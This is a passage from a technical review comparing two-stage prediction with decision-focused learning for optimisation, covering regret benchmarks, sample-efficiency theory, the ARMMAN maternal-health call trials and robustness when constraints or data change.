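| SPO+ | 0.120 ± 0.046 | 0.761 ± 0.242 | 2.281 ± 0.935 | 4.403 ± 1.491 |
| PEAR | 0.104 ± 0.038 | 0.774 ± 0.268 | 2.138 ± 0.762 | 4.246 ± 1.106 |
| Pogančić and colleagues' two-call method | 0.509 ± 0.109 | 2.131 ± 0.597 | 7.003 ± 1.936 | 14.828 ± 3.086 |

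Two-stage training and SPO+ perform almost equally well at degree 2, but at degree 8 two-stage training has 3.5 times the regret of SPO+. The two-call method was never clearly better than two-stage training, so training for the decision doesn't help much if the substitute for the missing gradient is poor.

This benchmark isolates the effect of the model's shape unusually well. Road costs add up along a path and are not multiplied together, so the mean is the right statistic to predict. The costs also contain no noise. Almost all of the two-stage regret at degree 8 must therefore come from fitting straight lines to steep curves.

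Lee and colleagues also multiplied each degree-8 cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Regret rose to 20.7% with two-stage training and 10.5% with SPO+. They call this noise a form of misspecification, but it leaves the average costs unchanged, so it makes the task harder without making the model any more wrong. In a second task, choosing the most valuable items from 100 without exceeding a weight limit, regret at degree 8 was 2.3% with two-stage training and 0.8% with SPO+, a smaller absolute gap than in the first task.

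*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern when a linear model is used to repeatedly choose items whose costs follow a strongly curved relationship that changes over time. Over 5,000 rounds, its two decision-focused methods made larger prediction errors than a prediction-focused one but chose cheaper items. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (2024) and *Contextual Optimization Under Model Misspecification* (Bennouna, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) both propose surrogate losses designed for misspecified models.

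If the model's simplicity is the problem, a richer model should close the gap. Wang and Chen (2026) tested this in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, using records of 48,784 patients. They constructed a figure for how much each patient would benefit from extra care and trained models to predict it from 147 other features. An optimiser then divided a limited budget among 5,000 patients at a time, using a fairness measure that prioritises patients who would otherwise gain little.

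With a linear predictor, regret was 19.3% for two-stage training and 13.0% for the best method that took decisions into account. Two-stage regret fell to 15.5% with a small neural network, though results varied a lot between runs, and to 13.9% with a larger one. The best alternative had 12.9% regret with both networks, so its advantage shrank from about a third of the two-stage regret to 7%. Some of the remaining advantage may be due to the choice of statistic, because this measure of fairness isn't linear in the benefits. The advantage disappeared when those who gain least were given weaker priority.

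Surprisingly, training the linear predictor on regret alone gave a regret of 22.9%, worse than two-stage training. Training it on a mixture of regret and squared error gave 13.0%. Two-stage training and training on regret alone chose from the same set of linear models, so training on regret alone could in principle have found the two-stage model or a better one. It presumably got stuck during the search or fitted the training examples too closely. Adding an intermediate target improved the final decisions, even though the model was too simple to meet that target well.

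The results were much less clear for real share prices than for the synthetic roads. Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict the returns of large American companies over the next 21 trading days from the previous 63. An optimiser then used the predictions to build a portfolio that balanced expected return against risk. The data ran from 2010 to 2024, and the last fifth was the test set.

Regret, as a share of what perfect foresight would have achieved, was 90.8% ± 2.1 for two-stage training and 85.4% ± 6.9 for PEAR. Two other end-to-end methods fell in between. The spreads overlap, and every method fell far short of perfect foresight. This suggests that past prices contain little information about future returns, which changing the loss can't fix.

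PEAR's portfolios earned more, with an annual return of 58.8% ± 19.5 compared with 37.5% ± 6.2. But the five runs differed only in their random seeds and covered the same period of about three years, so they are weak evidence about how the methods would compare in another market.

### When no single forecast is enough

The shop's problem has a simple solution because one percentile determines one order. A hospital may have several kinds of patient and several teams, some of which can treat more than one kind. Managers set staffing levels in advance, then assign patients to teams as they arrive. In *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation*, Er and Liu (2025) looked for a demand forecast that would lead to the best staffing levels in problems like this. They found cases where no such forecast exists, including one with only two kinds of customer and three resources.

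Liu's general explanation is that two forecast numbers usually can't single out every possible combination of three staffing levels. Er and Liu worked out when a suitable forecast does exist and how to calculate it. On real hospital arrivals, using their corrected forecast led to lower costs than using the average number of patients.

End-to-end training can run into the same limit if the model still has to pass its information through the same few numbers. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025) shows that single-valued forecasts trained this way are sufficient for a large class of convex problems, but Cameron and colleagues prove that they are not always sufficient. Their counterexample can be told as a story about two bridges that either both close or both stay open, with equal probability. The model gives a planner one probability of closure for each bridge, and the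 planner treats the closures as independent. There are three plans:

- Plan A costs 1 if the bridges are in the same state, but is ruinous if only one of them closes.
- Plan B costs 10 if both stay open and almost nothing otherwise.
- Plan C costs 10 if both close and almost nothing otherwise.

Plan A is best, because B and C each cost about 5 on average. But if the separate probabilities for the two bridges allow for both closing and for both staying open, they also allow for only one closing. The planner will therefore never choose A, whichever loss the model was trained on. Predicting the probability of each combination of closures would solve the problem and still be readable. That takes four numbers for two bridges but more than a million for 20, so a complete intermediate target can become too large to learn or read.

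A gap between two-stage and end-to-end training is not by itself a reason to give up intermediate targets. In the stock and depot examples, the loss came from choosing a poor target, and a better one removed all of it. With the linear road-cost model, demanding accurate predictions itself hurt the decisions, because the model could only become more accurate in some places by becoming less accurate in others. That loss should shrink if developers can use a richer model and have enough data to train it.

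## When does two-stage training need less data?

How much data a model needs depends partly on its training objective. End-to-end training can lose information that two-stage training would use, because the decision loss is the same for all forecasts that lead to the same decision.

### Learning a single threshold

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, measured the effect of this lost information in a problem with one unknown number. The problem can be pictured as a trader who each day either buys a share or sells one short. If the price falls by $y$, buying loses $y$ and selling short earns $y$. Before choosing, the trader sees a signal $x$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The price then falls by $x$ on average, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ.

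The trader should buy when $x$ is below 0 and sell short when it is above 0. The model has the right form but an unknown threshold, θ. It predicts a fall of $x - \theta$, so the trader buys when $x$ is at most θ. The correct θ is 0. If training sets θ to 0.1, the trader wrongly buys when $x$ is between 0 and 0.1. This happens on 5% of days and costs an average of 0.1 each time, so the regret is 0.005. In general, the regret is $\theta^2/2$.

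Two-stage training with least squares sets θ to the average past signal minus the average past price fall. The signals cancel out, which leaves only the average noise, and after $n$ days this has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The average regret is half of that:

$$\text{two-stage regret} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2n}$$

With 100 days of data and σ = 1, it is 0.005.

End-to-end training picks the θ that would have given the lowest total cost over the past days. All values of θ between two neighbouring past signals lead to the same past decisions, so the data give no basis for choosing among them. Moving θ past a signal changes the total cost by twice that day's price fall, but when the signal is close to 0, the price fall is nearly all noise.

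As a rough calculation, about $n\theta/2$ of the past signals lie between 0 and θ, and they average $\theta/2$. Moving the threshold from 0 to θ should therefore raise the total cost by about $n\theta^2/2$, but noise typically changes it by about $2\sigma\sqrt{n\theta/2}$. The data can rule out a wrong θ only when the expected increase is larger than the noise, which requires θ above roughly $2(\sigma^2/n)^{1/3}$. Since regret is $\theta^2/2$, it should shrink in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$.

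Hu and colleagues checked this by simulation, with σ = 1 and 500 repetitions at each of several sample sizes $n$ from 32 to 2,048. Regret fell as $n^{-1.02}$ with two-stage training and as $n^{-0.669}$ with end-to-end training. At those rates, cutting regret to a tenth takes about 10 times as much data with two-stage training and about 30 times with end-to-end training.

The gap remains even without noise. A two-stage model can then find the threshold from a single past day, because the signal equals the price fall. End-to-end training learns only that the threshold lies somewhere between the highest negative signal and the lowest positive one. If it picks the lower end of that range, its average regret after 100 days is only about 0.0004, but two-stage training has had zero regret since the first day.

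### The general result for linear objectives

Hu and colleagues extended the comparison to any problem that has a linear objective and linear constraints. The result depends on how often two decisions are nearly tied. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference in average cost between the best decision and the next best. Their condition is that, for some number α and some constant $C$,

$$P\big(0 < \Delta(x) \le \delta\big) \;\le\; C\,\delta^{\alpha} \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0$$

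A larger α means fewer near-ties. For the trader, the gap is proportional to the signal's distance from 0, so halving δ halves the chance of a near-tie, which means α is 1. Hu and colleagues show that α is typically 1 when the features vary continuously and the average costs depend on them linearly.

A prediction error of size ε can change the decision only in near-ties, where the gap is smaller than about ε, and the wrong decision is then worse than the best one by at most about ε. Such near-ties make up a share of about $\varepsilon^\alpha$ of cases, so the regret is about $\varepsilon^{1+\alpha}$. A simple model of the correct form usually has an error of about $n^{-1/2}$, which gives the two-stage rates below.

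| Near-ties | Two-stage regret shrinks as | End-to-end regret shrinks as |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (α = 0) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| α = 1 | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-2/3}$ |
| α = 2 | $n^{-3/2}$ | $n^{-3/4}$ |
| General formula | $n^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$ | $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$ |

These rates leave out logarithmic factors. They also require that exact ties almost never occur and that a model with a small average error has a small error for nearly every input.

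The most important condition is that the model family contains the true relationship. Hu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better rate than end-to-end training if it assumes only that the best decision rule is among those it can choose. Two-stage training can achieve a better rate because it also assumes that the family contains the correct average costs. If that assumption is false, two-stage training's regret may never approach the lowest that the family allows, whereas end-to-end training's regret still does.

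They tested both situations on a grid of 40 roads similar to Lee and colleagues'. Each road's cost depended on five features and their products, and random noise changed it by up to 25%. Minimising regret directly was too hard to compute, so they used SPO+ for end-to-end training. They tried sample sizes from 50 to 1,000 and repeated the test 50 times at each size.

When the predictor included all the right products of the five features, two-stage training had lower regret. When it was linear in the features alone, SPO+ did better, though the regret was still high. With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate the true relationship without anyone specifying its form, two-stage training did almost as well as with the correct model, and SPO+ did worse. The theorems don't directly cover SPO+, so this experiment is separate evidence that two-stage training can need less data.

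Two-stage training can have this advantage only if someone recorded the intermediate quantities. Ride records, for instance, often contain the total time of a trip but not the time spent on each road. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) develops end-to-end training for such data. The records don't include how long a different route would have taken, so the method must estimate it. Two of the paper's three ways of doing so still rely on an intermediate prediction, the travel time for each road. A regression can recover these times from the trip totals if past drivers took enough different routes and didn't choose them for unrecorded reasons that also affected travel times.

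### Decisions that change gradually

A trader's decision jumps from one option to the other, but a shop can change its order by one unit. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) studied smoother, nonlinear problems like the shop's in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. In their version of two-stage training, the model describes the whole distribution of the uncertain quantity. Training uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. An optimiser then finds the best decision for that distribution.

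If the model family is correct and there is enough data, two-stage training is provably no more likely than end-to-end training to exceed any given level of regret. Both methods' regret shrinks as $1/n$ in these problems, so the advantage of two-stage training is a constant factor and does not grow with the amount of data.

The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical result in statistics that limits how precisely any method can estimate a parameter from a given amount of data. Maximum likelihood reaches that limit in large samples. Choosing the parameters that would have led to the best past decisions can't give more precise estimates than maximum likelihood in large samples, and usually gives less precise ones.

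The shop with a shortage cost of 9 and a surplus cost of 1 illustrates the size of the factor. Suppose daily demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around an unknown mean, so the best order is the mean plus 1.28. Two-stage training averages past demand and adds 1.28. End-to-end training picks the order that would have cost the least on past days, which is the 90th percentile of recorded demand. That percentile depends on how many days fell above or below a certain level, and hardly at all on how far. With $n$ days of records, standard large-sample formulas give an average regret of about $0.88/n$ for two-stage training and $2.6/n$ for end-to-end training, so end-to-end training needs almost three times as many days to do equally well.

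Two-stage training needs less data here because it assumes a shape for the distribution of demand. Predicting the 90th percentile with the pinball loss makes no such assumption and is equivalent here to end-to-end training, so it needs just as much data.

If the model family is wrong, the order reverses. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that each method's regret then approaches a limit that more data can't lower, and that this limit is at least as high for two-stage training as for end-to-end training. They also considered a third method, which ignores the model and chooses the decision with the lowest average past cost. It ranked last when the model was correct and first when it was wrong.

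### Models that are slightly wrong

Taken literally, the 2023 result means that even the smallest error in the model reverses the ranking. Hardly any model is exactly right, so the theorem would almost never favour two-stage training. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) calls the earlier comparison "discontinuous" and replaces it with one that accounts for the size of the model's error and the amount of data.

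Suppose the standard deviation of the shop's demand is really 1.1, but the model still assumes 1. The best order is now the mean plus 1.41, so two-stage training orders about 0.13 too little however many records it has, and its regret can't fall below about 0.014. End-to-end training has no such floor here, but its estimate varies more from one set of records to another. By the same large-sample approximations, the average regret is:

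| Days of records | Two-stage | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

The two methods perform equally well at about 120 days. If the true standard deviation were 1.01, they would not do so until about 12,000 days. The smaller the error in the model, the longer two-stage training does better, with no sudden switch.

The 2025 paper explains this by splitting regret into three parts:

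- *The floor* doesn't depend on the amount of data. It is never higher for end-to-end training.
- *A part that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$* is zero for end-to-end training. When the model is wrong, two-stage training can settle on a decision that a small change would improve. Estimation errors in one direction then lower its cost and errors in the other direction raise it. These effects cancel on average, but they make the regret less predictable.
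- *A part that shrinks as $1/n$* comes from the remaining imprecision of the estimates. It is smaller for two-stage training when the model is nearly right.

End-to-end training is therefore at least as good on the first two parts, which dominate when there is a lot of data or the model is badly wrong. Two-stage training can do better when those two parts are small enough for the third to matter.

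For a slightly wrong model, the paper proves that very large regrets are less likely with two-stage training than with end-to-end training, apart from an error term that vanishes as the data grow. It does not prove that two-stage training has lower average regret. In the shop with 50 days of records, the chance of a regret above 0.1 is roughly 9% for two-stage training and 18% for end-to-end training. Elmachtoub and colleagues nevertheless describe any advantage of two-stage training under a wrong model as relatively minor.

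### Simulations that point the other way

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) found in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* that decision-focused learning had a larger advantage with less data. In their simulations, a planner can help 20 out of 100 people at each of ten steps. Each person moves between better and worse states, with probabilities that depend on whether they receive help. A neural network predicts these probabilities from 16 features per person, and a planning rule uses them to rank people by how much they would benefit from help.

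The training data were records of all ten steps under randomly chosen help. When Wang and colleagues used fewer records, the gap between the two methods widened. They suggest that with plenty of data, the two-stage network predicts the probabilities so well that its plans are nearly the best possible, so training on the decision adds little. With little data, the predictions contain large errors, and where those errors fall matters more. They conclude that two-stage training, which also takes less computation, may be good enough when data are plentiful.

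This result doesn't contradict the theorems, though it appears to, because they don't cover Wang and colleagues' network. The 2023 ordering describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. The 2025 bounds apply at any sample size, but their error terms can be as large as a multiple of $q^{9/4}/\sqrt{n}$, where $q$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of examples. The network has more than 1,000 parameters, so if we ignore the unknown multiple, the error term would fall below 1 only after more than ten trillion examples. With fewer examples, the bound gives no information, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

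The network may also be unable to represent the true relationship. Wang and colleagues produced the features by passing each person's true probabilities through another network with random weights, and the predictor may not be able to reverse this. But a fixed error of that kind would not explain why the gap between the two methods narrowed as the data increased. In the shop example, the wrong standard deviation favours end-to-end training more with more data.

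More likely, the network's errors were large with few records and became small with many. A flexible network with little data can behave like a model that is too simple, even if some setting of its weights would be correct. Until training can find that setting, decision-focused learning has the same advantage it has with a misspecified model. The shop's model is different because it has only one unknown number, which 50 days of records are enough to estimate well.

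The end-to-end method in the trader example minimises the exact cost of past decisions, so it can't distinguish between thresholds that lead to the same decisions. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the strict choice of the top 20 people with a gradual one, so their loss changes with each person's distance from the cut-off. Their training probably uses more of the information in the data as a result.

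A small dataset is therefore a reason to use two-stage training when the form of the model is known and only a few numbers are missing. The case is weaker for a large network whose features are only loosely related to the intermediate target, but the evidence is mixed. The kernel model in Hu and colleagues' road experiment was also flexible, yet two-stage training still did better with at most 1,000 examples. Each of those examples gave the cost of all 40 roads to within 25%, whereas each step in Wang and colleagues' records shows only which state a person moved to, a much noisier measure of the underlying probability. This difference in noise may explain the different results, but neither experiment varied the noise in the intermediate labels alone.

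## What happened when both methods were tried in a health programme?

The first large field trial of decision-focused learning took place in India in 2022. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. Many stop listening, and 22% leave the programme within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but staff can call only a few hundred mothers a week. Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023) compared two-stage and decision-focused training as ways of choosing whom to call in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*.

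### Four predictions for each mother

The messages last about a minute on average. Verma and colleagues counted a mother as listening in a given week if she heard more than 30 seconds of at least one message. A neural network used details such as her age, income, education and stage of pregnancy to predict four probabilities, which are the intermediate targets. Two were her chances of listening next week, with and without a live call, if she was listening now. The other two were the same chances if she wasn't.

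A standard planning rule turns them into a priority score called the Whittle index. If the planner received a bonus for not calling a mother, her index would be the smallest bonus that made not calling her as attractive as calling her. If only next week mattered, the index would be the amount by which a call raises her chance of listening. A mother whose chance would rise from 20% to 50% would score 0.3, and one whose chance would rise from 70% to 75% would score 0.05. The full index also counts the benefit in later weeks. Each week, the programme calls the mothers with the highest scores.

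More accurate predictions can give a worse ranking of the mothers. If the network predicts 40% and 70% for the first mother, both predictions are 20 points too high, but the predicted gain from calling her is still correct at 30 points. Predictions of 30% and 40% are each 10 points off, but the predicted gain falls to 10 points, so she might not get a call.

Both methods trained a network of the same design on five weeks of records from 19,944 mothers. Two-stage training adjusted the network to maximise the probability it assigned to the recorded week-to-week changes. Only 3% of those changes followed a live call, so the loss depended almost entirely on how mothers behave without one. The priority score depends equally on how they behave with and without a call.

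Decision-focused training used the gradual cut-off method that Wang and colleagues had tested in simulations. The software used past records to estimate how much listening the network's choice of calls would have produced, and adjusted the network to raise that estimate. Staff had chosen the recorded calls by a different rule, so the final loss was uncertain too.

### The trial and its results

Verma and colleagues randomly divided 9,000 mothers into three groups of 3,000. All of them kept receiving the automated messages. In two of the groups, health workers also made 300 live calls a week for six weeks. The two-stage network selected which mothers to call in one group, and the decision-focused network selected them in the other. The third group, the control, got no live calls. The researchers then tracked all three groups for another four weeks.

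They measured success in *engagement drops*. A mother who was listening at the start but not in a later week adds one drop for that week, and a mother who has started listening subtracts one. The control group had 1,765 drops over the ten weeks.

| Group | Drops prevented, compared with control | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 560 | 31% | 0.024 |
| Two-stage | 181 | 10% | 0.48 |

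The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the decision-focused result is statistically significant. The effect was modest, at about 0.19 extra weeks of listening per mother (560 drops divided by 3,000 mothers).

Only one method had a statistically significant effect, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Verma and colleagues reported no direct test of that difference on this measure, so this is a rough estimate from their figures. The effects were 0.19 and 0.06 weeks per mother, and the p-values imply a standard error of about 0.085 for each. The difference of 0.13 weeks would then have a p-value of about 0.13.

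The study directly compared how much listening changed under each method from the 14 days before a call to the 14 days after it. Mothers in the decision-focused group listened to an average of 17 more seconds of each message after the call, compared with 7 more in the two-stage group, a significant difference. But the two networks chose different mothers, and if one network tended to choose mothers having an unusually bad fortnight, those mothers' listening would have recovered somewhat without a call.

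Verma and colleagues also attached an erratum to their main significance analysis, acknowledging that its validity was uncertain. Standard tests assume that each person's result is independent of everyone else's, but whether one mother gets a call depends on how the others in her group score. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the trial with a method that accounts for this dependence. They compared the mothers each network chose with those it would have chosen in the control group. This also removes the noise from the 40% of mothers in each treated group who never got a call.

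Across all 1,800 calls in each group, Boehmer and colleagues could not establish a benefit for two-stage training, and the result for decision-focused training was borderline. The results were clearer for calls made in the early weeks, which went to the mothers with the highest scores. Among these, the decision-focused calls had a significant benefit with or without adjustment for differences between the mothers, while the two-stage calls had one only with the adjustment. So the two-stage network probably found some mothers whom a call would help. The evidence still favours the decision-focused network, but by a smaller margin than 560 to 181.

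### What the two networks had learned

After the trial, Verma and colleagues estimated each mother's true probabilities from her behaviour and worked out an ideal list of mothers to call. They checked both networks against these estimates. The log loss in the table penalises a network for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better.

| Measure | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
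| Average error in the probabilities, all mothers | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average error, mothers on the ideal list | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Log loss, all mothers | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Log loss, mothers on the ideal list | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Share of chosen mothers who were on the ideal list | 41% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the ideal order | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The decision-focused network made worse predictions overall than the two-stage method, but it chose nearly twice as many of the mothers on the ideal list, and its predictions for those mothers were slightly more accurate. Its priority scores formed two clusters, as if it had learned to separate the mothers worth calling from the rest, while the two-stage scores formed a single cluster.

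Predicting 50% for every mother would give a log loss of 0.69 per weekly change. If the table's figures are averages per weekly change, the decision-focused probabilities were less accurate across all mothers than that 50% prediction. The two-stage probabilities were much more accurate overall, but no better than predicting 50% for the mothers who mattered most.

These checks also have a weakness, because no mother received more than one live call during the trial and many received none. The "true" effect of a call on any one mother must therefore be largely a guess based on other mothers, so the small gap between 0.35 and 0.37 means little. The difference in the choice of mothers is larger and fits the trial's results better.

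Verma and colleagues attribute part of the two-stage network's problems to the shortage of past calls in the training data. Giving more weight to the few records that follow a call might help, as might training the network to predict the effect of a call directly, but they tested neither. As in the depot example, a better intermediate target might have removed the disadvantage of two-stage training.

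Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, review five years of the project, whose system has served more than 350,000 mothers. They conclude that a slightly inaccurate model is far more valuable than an accurate one if it leads to better decisions. That is reasonable for choosing whom to call, but an average error of 31 percentage points isn't slight. They also describe the 560 drops as an advantage over the two-stage group, but that figure is relative to the control group, and the gap between the two methods is 379.

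### Earlier trials of two-stage training

Two-stage training had done much better the year before. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers in three groups. One group received calls chosen by a two-stage method, one received the same number of calls in order of enrolment, and one received none. The two-stage method prevented 622 of 1,944 drops, or 32% (p = 0.044). Calling in order of enrolment prevented 101, or 5% (p = 0.74).

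The figure of 622 may be an underestimate. Mate, Wilder and colleagues (2023) put it at 815 in *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation*. They reduced the noise by averaging over all the ways of swapping mothers between groups that would have left every call unchanged.

The 32% reduction is almost the same as the decision-focused network's 31% in the later trial, and it took fewer calls. Health workers called about 20% of the two-stage group in 2021, compared with 60% of each treated group in 2022. Each call prevented roughly 0.4 drops in 2021, compared with 0.3 for the decision-focused network and 0.1 for the two-stage network in 2022. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the trials involved different mothers and ran for different lengths of time. The 2021 system was also a different kind of two-stage model. It sorted past mothers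 into 40 groups by how they behaved without calls, pooled the records in each group to estimate the four probabilities, and assigned new mothers to groups by their registration details.

*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports two further studies of two-stage systems, one with 44,000 mothers in January 2022 and one with 15,000 in May 2022. Neither found a significant reduction in drops. The predictions in May 2022 were more accurate than those in the successful trial of April 2021, with an average error of 0.30 instead of 0.33, but the calls helped less.

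The ranking seems to explain the result. For the 200 mothers with the highest predicted scores, the researchers measured the gap between each mother's predicted rank and her rank by observed behaviour, as a fraction of the whole group. The average gap was 0.44 in April 2021, 0.50 in January 2022 and 0.49 in May 2022. Picking 200 names at random would give just under 0.5, so the two later systems ranked mothers about as well as chance.

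An organisation could keep two-stage training, which aims for accurate probabilities, and use this measure to check whether the resulting ranking is good enough for the decision. The studies also show how much one method's results can vary from year to year. Only one of these trials compared decision-focused training with two-stage training, so nobody knows whether the decision-focused method would keep its advantage in a second.

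### Was listening the right objective?

Both networks chose mothers in order to increase listening, but ARMMAN's goal is healthier mothers and babies. Listening is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that goal. The mothers who respond to a call by listening more may not be the ones whose health would benefit most.

In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether the calls changed what mothers knew and did. They randomly assigned 34,453 mothers, who had registered in three monthly cohorts in late 2023, to a group that could receive decision-focused calls or to a control group. As in the re-analysis of the earlier trial, they also used the network to identify the control mothers it would have selected for calls. Months later, interviewers who didn't know each mother's group asked 23 questions about health and the programme. They reached 701 mothers who had taken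 a live call and 850 from the control group.

The main results cover the first two cohorts:

| Question | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth, "correct" answers | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe all three differences as statistically significant, but the one for iron misses the usual threshold. With 23 questions, about one would pass that threshold by chance if the calls changed nothing. A strict correction for the number of questions would require a p-value of about 0.002, which none of the three meets. The third cohort showed no significant difference, perhaps because its mothers were already listening more.

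The question about birth weight is also hard to interpret. The survey counted an answer as correct if the baby weighed 2.5 kilograms or more, and about 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew the weight. A higher score could therefore mean that the babies were heavier, not that the mothers knew more.

The two groups may not have been fully comparable. The called group included only mothers who had answered the live call, about 77% of those chosen, while the control group was not filtered this way. Mothers who pick up the phone may also be more likely to take their tablets. Dasgupta and colleagues matched mothers with similar priority scores, but this may not remove the difference. The calls may well have encouraged some mothers to keep taking calcium, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the calls increased listening.

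The follow-up compared decision-focused calls with no calls. It included no two-stage group, so it can't show whether the extra listening from decision-focused training led to any extra health benefit.

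## Which method holds up when the task or the data change?

The two networks in ARMMAN's trial faced much the same task in use as in training, but the task or the data may change in a programme that runs for years. The programme may hire more callers, which changes the constraints, or enrol mothers in another region, which changes the data. Staff may also enter some mothers' details wrongly, which corrupts the inputs. Researchers have tested changes like these on other problems, and two-stage training has its clearest advantage when the constraints change.

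### New constraints and new goals

Lee and colleagues trained predictors for one task and used them for another without retraining. The true costs came from the same process in both tasks, so only the feasible set changed.

One test used a grid of 40 roads. In training, every trip ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, along roads leading right or down, while test trips ran from the bottom left to the top right, along roads leading right or up. Another test used the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items within a weight limit. The limit was half of the items' total weight in training, and was then tightened to 30% or loosened to as much as 90% for the test.

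The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible result at degree 8, where the linear predictor fits worst. LAVA is a recent decision-focused method that avoids calling a solver during training by working out beforehand which corners of the feasible set are neighbours.

| Training method | Old trip | New trip | Knapsack, 50% | Knapsack, 30% | Knapsack, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 15.4 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
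| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Adding noise | 5.2 | 32.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Two-call method | 14.8 | 31.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| LAVA | 6.2 | 123.4 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| PEAR | 4.2 | 21.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

On the new trip, two-stage training did about as well as before, while the regret of every decision-focused method at least doubled. The contrast is sharper at degree 2, where SPO+ and two-stage training were about equal on the old trip, but on the new one SPO+ had a regret of 9.4% and two-stage training still had 0.14%.

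For example, suppose that at a junction in the middle of the grid, a predictor overestimates the roads to the left and above by 5 each and underestimates the roads to the right and below by 5 each. Every old trip through the junction enters from the left or above and leaves to the right or downwards, so the two errors cancel and the decision loss filters them out.

On the new trip, traffic runs up instead of down. If each road still costs the same, the cost of a route that enters from the left and leaves upwards now looks 10 too high, and the cost of one that enters from below and leaves to the right looks 10 too low. Two-stage training avoids this because squared error penalises the mistake on each road separately. Any trip's cost is the sum of its road costs, so a predictor that gets every road's cost roughly right can also be used for trips nobody planned for.

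The prediction errors that Lee and colleagues measured fit this explanation. At degree 8, the mean squared error was 4.6 for two-stage training, 5.2 for PEAR, about 5.6 for both adding noise and the two-call method, 6.2 for SPO+ and 7.9 for LAVA. Regret on the new trip rises in almost the same order. PEAR adds back a little of the prediction error that the decision loss discards, which may be why it came closest to two-stage training, but Lee and colleagues did not test PEAR on the new trip without that addition.

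A few new trips may not justify choosing two-stage training. By these figures, a company using one predictor for both kinds of trip at degree 8 would do better with two-stage training than with SPO+ once roughly 27% of its trips were new, and better than with PEAR once about 60% were. At degree 2, where SPO+ had almost no advantage on familiar trips, two-stage training would do better than SPO+ even if less than 1% of trips were new.

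With the tighter knapsack, by contrast, two-stage regret rose by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for SPO+ and PEAR, although their regret grew by a larger proportion. Lee and colleagues suggest that the decision-focused methods had learned to rank the items, which remains useful when fewer items fit.

Results on the looser knapsack suggest that this ranking was only partly reliable. When 90% of the items' total weight fits, the main choice is which of the least valuable items to leave out. A knapsack that holds half the weight would exclude those items anyway, so training on it gives little information about their order. On the looser knapsack, two-stage training did better than every decision-focused method except PEAR.

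In the third test, the optimiser built share portfolios. It could only buy shares during training, but afterwards it could also sell them short. Two-stage training had the highest regret before the change, at 90.8%, and the lowest after it. When the short position in any one share could reach 10% of the portfolio, two-stage training had a regret of 119.9% and PEAR had 124.1%. When the limit was 100%, the figures were 138.3% and 153.4%, and two other end-to-end methods exceeded 160%.

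An optimiser that can only buy gives a share with poor prospects a weight of zero, however poor they are. Once it can sell short, the size of the predicted loss determines how much it sells, so errors in that prediction, which used to be harmless, become expensive. A regret above 100% means that the portfolio lost money after allowing for risk, so two-stage training was the most robust method only in the sense that it lost the least.

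Goals can change as well as constraints, for example when a doctor decides to give more weight to side effects. Many models of how a patient responds lead to equally good decisions under one goal. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023) presents a method that searches among these models for one that also does well, on average, across the goals that might apply later. Users have to foresee the range of those goals, though they need to supply only its limits. A two-stage model doesn't need this range, but if it is too simple to be accurate everywhere, its errors may fall where they lead to bad decisions under the new goal.

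### New data

Two-stage training handles a change in the data less well, because a predictor that was accurate on the old data may be wrong about the new data. There is also less research on this kind of change. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) points out that work on decision-based losses has mostly assumed that the data distribution stays the same.

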